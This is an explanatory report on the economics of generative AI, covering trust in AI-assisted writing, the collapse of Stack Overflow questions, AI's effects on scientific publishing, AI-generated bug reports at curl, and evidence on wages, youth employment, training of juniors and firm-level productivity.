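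In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators were willing to pay about 6% more for independent checks, such as background investigations, when writers had used ChatGPT (an average of about $39, up from $37). This is a sign of lower trust, but the increase is too small to suggest a large shift to new methods of evaluation.

A paid work trial is the most direct way to see what someone can do. Suppose a bad hire costs a company $10,000, and a trial costs $1,500 and lets the company choose well 95% of the time. When the company chose well 85% of the time using letters, a trial would have saved only $1,000 in expected losses, so it wasn't worthwhile. If AI-written letters lower that rate to 70%, a trial saves $2,500, and the company starts using one.

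The company now makes better hires than before AI, but its total expected cost per hire has risen from $1,500 to $2,000. A study of the quality of its hires would show an improvement, while a forecast that ignored trials would show a loss of $1,500 instead of the actual $500. Trials also exclude people who can't take a week off from a full-time job to try another, though someone who is unemployed might welcome the week's pay.

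AI may make some replacement hires cheaper. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 job applicants. With the AI interviewer, 12% more applicants received offers, 18% more started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Since the last two increases are nearly equal, the people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay 30 days as those who started after a human one. The result doesn't show whether total employment rose, because some of the extra recruits might otherwise have worked elsewhere.

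In that experiment, 78% of applicants preferred the AI interviewer, but people who dislike AI interviews may never apply. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would match them with employers than when they expected a human to do it or heard nothing about the method. A company that surveys only its applicants would miss these people, just as METR's experiment missed the tasks that developers refused to do without AI.

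## Evidence from online platforms, science and workplaces on trust and shared knowledge

An employer who doubts a cover letter can test the applicant, but someone reading a consultant's report, a bug report or a scientific paper often has no easy way to check it, and judges it partly by how reliable such documents usually are. The writers all share that reputation, so one careless writer can make readers trust the others less.

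### How careless work devalues careful work

George Akerlof explained the mechanism with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know whether a car is good or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and, in turn, the price.

In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, who therefore won't pay 1. The same happens at any other price, so nobody trades. The harm from dishonesty therefore includes the honest trade it prevents as well as the money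 that cheated buyers lose.

AI can create the same problem by making careless work look careful. Suppose 100 consultants each sell a report that takes $60 of effort and is worth $100 to a client. With AI, they can produce a similar-looking report for $5 that is worth only $20. Clients can't tell the reports apart, so they pay the average value. The first consultant to switch saves $55, but the price of every report falls by 80 cents, so she gains $54.20 and the other 99 lose 80 cents each. If all of them switch, the price falls to $20 and each earns $15 instead of $40. Multiplying the first consultant's gain by 100 would predict a total gain of $5,420, but the consultants lose $2,500 in total.

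This loss is an externality, not just a price effect, since clients pay less only because the reports are worth less. The loss depends on the AI reports being much worse. If they were worth $90, each consultant would earn $85 after everyone switched.

Consultants with regular clients have less reason to switch, because those clients would eventually notice and leave. The danger is greatest among strangers and where nobody checks. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, makes a similar argument about people who rely on AI answers. In his model, which he doesn't test on data, delegating to AI suits each user but lowers everyone's standards of evidence unless institutions set rules.

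### Questions that programmers no longer ask in public

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where other people could find the answers later. They posted 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The monthly figure fell from 109,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to about 1,000 by September 2026 (Cornelißen, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, 2026). Counts for recent months vary by several hundred depending on when someone queries the database, which is small compared with the 99% fall.

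The number of monthly questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half between its peak in March 2014 and ChatGPT's launch, and many users blamed moderators who were quick to close questions and unfriendly to beginners. To separate AI's effect from this trend, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, where they expected ChatGPT to be less useful or harder to get. In an early version of their study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), they estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting by 16%. The version published in 2024 put the fall at 25% within six months, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

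Such estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by 5% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found false "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different types of community were already growing at different rates.

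This casts doubt on the exact size of the early estimates for Stack Overflow, but such drift can't plausibly explain the loss of nearly all its questions by 2026. The Reddit result also covers only the first months of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used AI. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

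### Lost knowledge or fewer duplicates

A question that repeats an old one adds little to shared knowledge. If AI answers it, the programmer gets help sooner and volunteers don't have to point to the earlier answer. The question count alone doesn't show how much of the decline was a harmless loss of duplicates. But even if 90% of the questions in November 2022 were duplicates, about 11,000 were new. The site now receives only about 1,000 questions a month in total, so new questions would still have fallen by at least nine tenths.

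In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which questions disappeared. They used AI to classify a sample of 54,600 questions about Python programming by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, basic questions fell from a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first and that more complex knowledge persists.

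However, those are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. The numbers below apply those shares to the whole site, on the assumption that questions about other languages changed in the same way and that users posted about 4,000 questions in December 2025.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share in late 2025 | Questions in November 2022 | Questions in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 36,000 | 300 |
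| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 58,000 | 1,400 |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | 16,000 | 2,200 |

The number of advanced questions therefore fell by more than 85%, even though their share more than tripled. Duplicates can't account for all of the early decline either. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors found that the typical post received about as many votes after ChatGPT's launch as before. If only poor questions had disappeared, the average number of votes should have risen.

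Fewer questions don't necessarily mean less knowledge. Some answers were already in software manuals, where AI can find them, and programmers also share solutions elsewhere. One study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found no decline in Reddit's developer communities. Stack Overflow's archive of some 24 million questions is also still online. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argued that critics were mistaking a change in how people get knowledge for a loss of knowledge, since AI systems learn from the site's archive. In the company's survey of developers, which drew 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026), 64% said they visited the site less often for simple questions.

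But the archive is getting older, and a solution found in a private chat helps only the person who asked. Cornelißen points out that a public thread also had a date and comments from people who had tried the answer, including warnings that it no longer worked with a newer version. The loss is likely to be greatest for new software with poor documentation. Counting the missing questions isn't enough to measure the loss, which also depends on how many later readers each answer would have helped and whether AI could have helped them anyway.

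### Scientists who use AI publish more

Natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found this in 41 million papers from 1980 to 2025. Most of the AI was older machine learning, such as software that classifies images, not chatbots.

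The threefold difference can't be read as the effect of adopting AI. Well-funded laboratories with plenty of data can more easily use AI and also publish more. The study's definition of an AI user also skews the comparison, because it includes anyone who has published a paper that uses AI. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 5% for a scientist with five. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

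Citations are partly positional, since authors can cite only so many papers and readers have limited time. They therefore would not multiply by five if everyone used AI.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots more directly, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They searched each abstract for word patterns typical of AI, then compared authors' output before and after their first AI-assisted paper with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted AI. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, by 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv and by 60% on the social science archive SSRN.

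Following the same authors over time is a better test than comparing different people. But an author who finishes several papers in a busy year has more chances to be identified as an AI user that year, which makes AI look like the cause of the higher output. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. Their estimates are largest, at 43 to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that AI helps people write in a second language.

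More papers also mean more work for reviewers. If every scientist submitted 50% more papers and reviewers spent the same total time on them, each paper would get a third less review time.

### Polished prose as a poor guide to quality

Reviewers can also no longer use complex prose as a shortcut for judging papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose, with longer words and sentences, was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Tailored letters on Freelancer.com also became less useful as a signal, but that signal weakened rather than reversed.

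Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and reviewers may dislike prose that sounds like AI. If so, part of the reversal reflects distrust of AI writing rather than weaker research. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a sign of poor scholarship.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. Scientists who write in a second language would then lose some of what they have gained from AI, much as newcomers lose out when employers rely on work histories.

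### Whether science is getting narrower

Hao and colleagues also reported that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". They used a language model to place papers on a kind of map, with similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range than batches of other papers, apparently because AI users favour subjects with plenty of data. Papers citing the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers citing the same non-AI study.

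The study compares two groups of papers and doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad collection doesn't make the collection narrower unless the scientists would otherwise have worked on more unusual subjects, and the study doesn't show whether they would have.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks whole fields, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It measures variety by how much pairs of papers differ in vocabulary and technical terms. Variety stayed almost constant in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but it had been falling since 2015 as researchers crowded into deep learning, and the decline has slowed slightly since 2021.

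Much of the apparent sharp drop in the variety of text in health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions, which journals had begun to print in more papers. An AI monoculture would also reduce variety, but the trend was close to flat after Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases.

Their method could miss a modest narrowing, because two papers picked at random have very little in common to begin with. It also has no comparison group of fields without AI. Still, they found no sign of a large loss of variety so far. AI may even have widened scientists' attention in one respect. Authors in the Kusumegi study who adopted AI went on to cite more books and somewhat newer and less famous papers, which benefits researchers whose work others overlook.

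### Leaving the checking to others

A person can produce a plausible bug report with AI in minutes, but a programmer may need hours to find out that the bug doesn't exist. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in January 2026 that the share of reports that described a real flaw fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. If each report took an hour to check, finding one real flaw would have taken, on average, less than seven hours in the earlier years and more than 20 in 2025.

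Stenberg blamed much of this on AI-written reports and ended the rewards that month. People now have less reason to send worthless reports, but honest researchers also lose their pay, as in Akerlof's market. The problem is unchecked output rather than AI itself. In 2025, a researcher who used AI tools carefully sent curl a list of possible problems that led to dozens of fixes. Better tools could raise the share of genuine reports, though maintainers would still have to confirm and fix each flaw.

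Scientific reviewers can pass the burden on again by using AI themselves. Each reviewer who does this saves time, but authors and editors then have less reason to trust any review. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for a leading machine-learning conference. Pangram has a commercial interest in the problem, and its estimate can't show how many of those reviewers had read the papers and used AI only to write up their opinions.

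Workers who use AI can also create extra work for their colleagues. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in 2025 about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. About 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took almost two hours to deal with. BetterUp calculated from these answers that workslop would cost a company with 10,000 employees more than $9 million a year.

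That figure relies on people's memory and on their guesses about which work involved AI. It also leaves out the time senders saved and the careless work that colleagues sent one another before AI. But it illustrates what experiments on individual workers can miss. If AI saves the sender an hour but adds two hours to the recipient's work, a study of the sender alone would show a gain of an hour, even though the company lost an hour overall.

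Sending it does at least harm the sender's reputation. About half of the recipients thought the colleague less capable and reliable afterwards, and 42% thought them less trustworthy. Curl's maintainers can't penalize a stranger this way, because the stranger can open a new account.

Trust between staff and employers also matters because some gains appear only when a whole workplace changes. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who use AI to write up their consultations. Each doctor can save time on notes individually, but the clinic can see more patients only if enough doctors reorganise their appointments. Doctors who expect the hospital to keep the benefit have no reason to reorganise, so they use the tool only for their notes. Ercole doesn't test the model on data. If the model is right, low trust would reduce the total gain even if nobody did careless work.

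### Why people hide their use of AI

One obvious remedy is for people to say when they have used AI, but doing so makes others trust them less. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this consistently across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). In one experiment, students' trust in a professor was 16% lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. People lost even more trust when someone else revealed their use of AI.

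Suppose readers give an author a trust score of 100 if they think she worked unaided, 84 if she discloses that she used AI, and 70 if someone else exposes her. Hiding her AI use then gives her a higher expected score unless the chance of exposure is more than 53%. For most everyday writing, that chance is surely lower, because AI use is hard to detect.

If everyone reasons this way, readers come to suspect undisclosed AI use. When half of all authors use AI and none admit it, readers might give every author a score of 92, halfway between 84 and 100. Anyone who disclosed would still drop to 84, so AI users stay silent, and authors who worked unaided lose 8 points. The average score is 92 with or without disclosure, so hiding AI use only shifts credit from unaided authors to AI users. The overall loss comes from readers no longer knowing which documents need checking, so they either check too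 many or miss the bad ones.

The penalty for admitting AI use may shrink as more people use AI. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll also found that people judged AI users to be lazier and less competent. But the penalty was smaller when AI clearly suited the task, and managers who often used AI themselves preferred job candidates who did too. Whether a smaller penalty would be an improvement depends on the quality of the work, which experiments on disclosure usually hold fixed. Distrusting AI-assisted work is a mistake if it is as good as other work, but sensible if it is worse.

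These experiments measure trust in a particular person or document and don't show that AI has made people less trusting in general. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and was still 34% in a Pew Research Center survey in 2023 and 2024. That question is too broad to detect a loss of trust in product reviews or strangers' emails, for example, and the survey came early in AI's spread. A better test would follow trust in one kind of document over several years and compare places where AI-written versions had become common with places where they were still rare.

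## Wage and employment records on who keeps the gains

A freelance copywriter starts using AI and writes twice as many articles in the same hours. If the price of an article stays the same, her income doubles. But if every copywriter does this, there are twice as many articles for sale, and the price has to fall until clients buy them all.

How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, doubling output multiplies the price by 2^(−1/e). Each writer sells twice as much at the new price, which multiplies her income by

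2^(1 − 1/e).

| Elasticity of demand, e | Change in price | Each writer's weekly income | Clients' weekly gain, per writer | Total weekly gain, per writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −75% | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 1 | −50% | $1,000 | $693 | $693 |
| 2 | −29% | $1,414 | $414 | $828 |

A lone adopter gains $1,000 a week. When everyone adopts, the combined gain to writers and clients is less than $1,000 per writer in every row, because clients value the extra articles less than the ones they were already buying. Clients gain in every row. In the first row, they gain $1,000 for every $500 a writer loses, so total welfare can rise even when pay falls, although the writers are worse off.

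A writer who refuses to use AI sells half as many articles as the others at the same price, so she earns half as much, whatever the elasticity. A study comparing users with non-users would therefore find that AI doubles a writer's income, even in the first row, where AI has halved that income.

The table holds the number of writers and their hours fixed. If AI made the work easy enough for beginners to take up, pay would fall further. If clients began writing their own articles with AI, they would buy fewer from writers at every price, and the elasticity wouldn't capture that.

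### Narrower gaps in skill and in pay

Wage compression is a narrowing of pay differences between workers. In many experiments, including the customer-support study, AI helped the weakest workers most. A review by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) calls this "skill compression" within occupations, but notes that most datasets show little sign of falling wages across the economy. Evidence that AI narrows performance gaps within a job does not establish that it narrows pay gaps across the labour market.

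Suppose a beginner writes 20 articles a month and an expert writes 30, at $100 each, so they earn $2,000 and $3,000. AI raises their output to 36 and 40 articles, and the price falls to $60. The beginner now earns $2,160 and the expert $2,400, so the gap between them has shrunk from $1,000 to $240. But the gap between the average writer and a lawyer who still earns $5,000 a month has grown from $2,500 to $2,720.

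How automation affects an occupation's pay depends partly on which tasks it takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two office jobs in the United States that computers changed a great deal. Accounting clerks lost mostly simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks lost the harder tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting and stocking.

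| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks: typical hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks: typical hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain this by the number of people who can do the job. When a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. When it takes over the simple tasks, fewer people qualify for what remains, so pay rises and employment falls. They found this pattern across 303 occupations, using the rarity of the words in a task's description to judge how much expertise it required.

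They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because customers wanted only so much bookkeeping, and fewer, more productive clerks could supply it. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above one.

In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the idea to AI, arguing that AI could open some occupations to more people while making others harder to enter. If beginners with AI can nearly match experts, AI has probably taken over some of the expert work, and the theory predicts that pay in the occupation will fall. That drop would narrow pay gaps across the labor market if the occupation had been well paid, but widen them if it had been badly paid. Thompson's example, in an article from MIT Sloan, is taxi driving, where satellite navigation replaced knowledge of the streets and led to "lower wages, but many more drivers". Although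 wages fell, some of the new drivers may have come from jobs that paid even less.

### Danish workers' pay

Most employees aren't paid by the piece, so their employers largely decide how much of any gain reaches them. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including software development, teaching and journalism. Chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working time, about an hour a week. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that workers received 3 to 7% of this gain as higher earnings. For someone earning $50,000 a year, that is $42 to $98 a year.

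They revised the paper in March 2026, and the new version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, puts more weight on how work has changed.

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pay records end in | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average effects on users' earnings ruled out | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| Share of gains passed into pay | 3–7% | Not given in the main text |

The confidence bounds leave more doubt about who kept the gains than the 3 to 7% figure suggests. A 1% rise in earnings would equal more than a third of the 2.8% time saving, and a 2% rise about 70% of it. The pay records therefore rule out workers having received the whole gain, but on their own they don't show that workers received almost none of it.

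Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT came out. Earnings did not detectably rise afterwards, even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

As in the copywriters' example, comparing users with non-users can't detect a change that affects both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard call such a change the "missing intercept" and offer several reasons to think it is small, including that the 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings stayed at about 20% and that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The stable share is the better evidence, because workers can't tell whether a raise was slightly smaller than it would have been without chatbots.

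If the gain didn't go into wages, it must have gone elsewhere or been smaller than users thought. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. That should benefit employers or their customers, but Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether output or profits had risen. Some of the extra work exists only because other people use AI. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new tasks because of AI, mostly dealing with students' use of it. Adding up the students' time savings would miss this extra work for teachers.

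The one clear change in the official records was that chatbot users switched occupations more often. Earnings for those who switched grew 12 percentage points more than for other employed Danes. This comparison probably overstates AI's effect on their earnings, since people often change occupation because they have found better pay. If they won jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants, part of their gain was also positional.

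Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared whole occupations in the United States in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* and got a different result. They found that after ChatGPT's release, earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to AI, while unemployment didn't change. Their method can pick up effects on people who don't use AI, which the Danish comparison can't, but it can also pick up the effects of anything else that happened to office jobs at the same time.

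### Freelancers' pay

Freelancers sell their work directly, so their prices and orders can change within weeks. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on a large online platform whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writing and editing, with freelancers in less affected fields. After ChatGPT's launch, the affected group won about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Good past reviews did not protect freelancers from these losses, and the most successful may have lost more than the rest. If so, AI narrowed the pay gap within the occupation by lowering pay at the top.

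Effects differ a lot by type of work. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025) estimated that demand for freelancers in work that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50% relative to its earlier trend. Demand for freelancers who could build chatbots nearly tripled. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found that translators lost work and income after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both.

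That contrast could arise because demand is more elastic for websites than for translations, or because clients translate their own documents with AI but still hire someone to build a website. In the second case, the client keeps the whole saving, and it doesn't appear in any freelancer's records. Pay could also fall because clients can no longer tell from application letters who is good. A platform's records also leave out what people earn elsewhere, so a translator who takes a salaried job looks the same as one who has no work.

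### Young workers in American payrolls

The largest effects on employment appear among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Older workers had no comparable gap.

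The gap is growing, but more slowly than the headline figures of 13% and 19% suggest. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

The 19% also doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, and ten move from the first group to the second. The first group now has 90 people, 18% fewer than the 110 in the second, but everyone still has a job. The paper's figures imply something similar for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample.

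| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the more exposed occupations | 57 | 51 |
| In the less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Total employment among young people fell by only 2%, but they fell behind because employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11% among those aged 35 to 40.

Firms reduced their young staff by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. Base pay hardly changed, perhaps because employers are slow to adjust it. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the exposed jobs. A study of wages alone would therefore have missed most of what happened. In the copywriters' example, by contrast, everyone keeps working and only their pay changes.

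Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The best evidence that it did comes from records of how people use the chatbot Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not where they mostly worked with it on tasks. The decline was also sharpest in the states that used AI most.

Critics have proposed other causes, including higher interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimate. The boom explains some of the fall, but the relative position of exposed jobs had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of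 AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen applied the same method to payroll records as closely as they could and still found a link with AI.

The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimated decline in the most exposed jobs, from 18 percentage points to 9. If graduates' prospects worsened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

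The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind that in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP records, but by only 2 points in a large government survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in others. Some young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may therefore have found similar work at employers outside the sample, in which case the losses at these firms would overstate the national loss. Changes in how the government weighted its survey may also explain part of the difference.

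Other American studies conflict, including two cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment had grown in sectors more exposed to AI. Lee Tucker found that exposed industries were hiring fewer young people, but also found signs that part of the trend had begun before ChatGPT.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in young people's employment in several exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and by their calculation, these workplaces' use of AI could explain at most 0.14 points of that. That limit applies only to direct effects. If firms without AI stopped hiring because they expected to use it soon, or because they had lost customers to firms that already did, the comparison would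 not show that effect. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

### Who trains the next experts

Hiring fewer junior staff could lead to a shortage of experienced staff later, which no current record shows. Firms have always had a reason to train too little, because general skills are useful to any employer and rivals can hire away the people they train. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in the 1960s. Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that firms get around it by having juniors do routine work that brings in money while they learn. A law firm, for instance, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer's contract reviews.

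AI can now do much of that work. Suppose that training a junior costs a firm $30,000 more than her work brings in, and that once she is experienced, she earns her employer $100,000 more than her salary. If she is equally likely to end up at any of ten firms, the one that trains her can expect only $10,000 of that. It saves $20,000 by not hiring her, but the ten firms together lose $70,000. Adding up the savings in each firm's accounts would therefore show a gain when the firms as a group had made a loss.

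If the firms compete for her and raise her salary by the full $100,000, she gets the benefit of the training instead. She would then be willing to pay the $30,000 herself, but few 22-year-olds have the money, and lenders can't easily take someone's future skills as collateral.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model when training juniors is still profitable. AI makes a beginner's work less valuable, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive, so juniors have more to learn and firms can earn more from them. Training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if a trained person working with AI produces more than Euler's number (about 2.718) times as much as AI alone.

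A simplified version shows where it comes from. Suppose a trained lawyer produces 100 a year. A junior works for almost nothing while she learns, but she can leave at any time and earn as much as she can already produce. She values income a year away about 20% less than income now. The longer the firm delays her full training, the less it can teach her at the start without her leaving, and the less she produces for the firm in the meantime. The firm's most profitable plan is to teach her enough immediately to produce 37 a year, which is 100 divided by 2.718, and the rest over five years.

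If AI alone produces 20, this plan still works. If AI produces 50, the firm has no use for a junior who produces less than that, so it has to teach her that much immediately. The remaining training lasts only three and a half years, and the firm's profit from it falls by 6%. If AI produces 80, the profit falls by about half. Training can therefore survive when the ratio is below the threshold of 2.718, but it is no longer guaranteed to. If AI produces 80 but also raises the trained lawyer's output to 220, the ratio is back above the threshold and the profit is more than twice the original.

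Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) lists some possible remedies. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some time after they qualify, governments could subsidise training, or universities could teach students enough to be more useful than AI from their first day at work.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, estimates how much the loss of training might slow a whole economy's growth. In his model, young people work alongside experts to learn skills that nobody can write down, and competing firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society as a whole. If AI takes over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth in American output per person falls by 0.05 percentage points in the long run. At 30%, it falls by 0.35 points, enough to cancel a one-off 7% productivity gain from AI within 20 years.

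Ide presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. He assumes that 65% of growth comes from passing on such skills and that every entry-level task teaches something useful, and he leaves out any discoveries that AI might help people make. He also considers AI assistants that give experienced workers the knowledge they failed to pick up when young. These assistants recover part of the loss, but they give juniors less reason to learn.

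There is some evidence that the process has begun. The American payroll records show firms hiring fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI while keeping their experienced staff. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* reports that AI is streamlining or taking over entry-level tasks such as research, basic coding and preliminary analysis.

Nobody has yet observed the shortage of experienced staff that the theory predicts, and it is too early to expect one. A 22-year-old who couldn't get a job at a law firm in 2023 might not have become a senior lawyer until the 2030s. If employers start to run short of experienced people, pay for them should rise faster than pay for beginners. In the ADP records, starting pay for older recruits has risen slightly faster in exposed jobs than in others, but pay for people who stayed with the same firm has risen more slowly.

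## Surveys and accounts of firms that adopt AI

The Danish pay records couldn't show how much employers had gained from AI. Other researchers have surveyed executives or compared the accounts of firms that use AI with those of firms that don't.

### What executives report about their own firms

Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers at three central banks and an Australian university surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) found that 69% of the firms used AI. However, 89% of executives had seen no effect on productivity at their own firm over the previous three years, and over 90% had seen none on employment, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

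The estimated productivity gain averaged 0.29%. Few executives could notice such a small change amid the ordinary ups and downs of sales, so when they report "no effect", there may often have been a small one.

A small effect is unsurprising because people used AI so little. Executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees for about 1.8, which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If those employees got 25% more done in the hours they used AI, a gain within the range found in worker-level trials, their total output would rise by only about 1%. This calculation is less useful for AI agents, which can work for hours on a task that takes a person minutes to set up.

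Part of that 1% may never show up in the firm's accounts. In *AI and productivity*, teraallas describes a "ladder of leakage" between the task and the economy. Workers may not use the time they save for anything more valuable, teams may keep their old division of work, and firms may leave budgets and staffing unchanged.

Executives expect larger effects over the next three years. The survey also asked about 3,000 American employees what AI would do at their firms.

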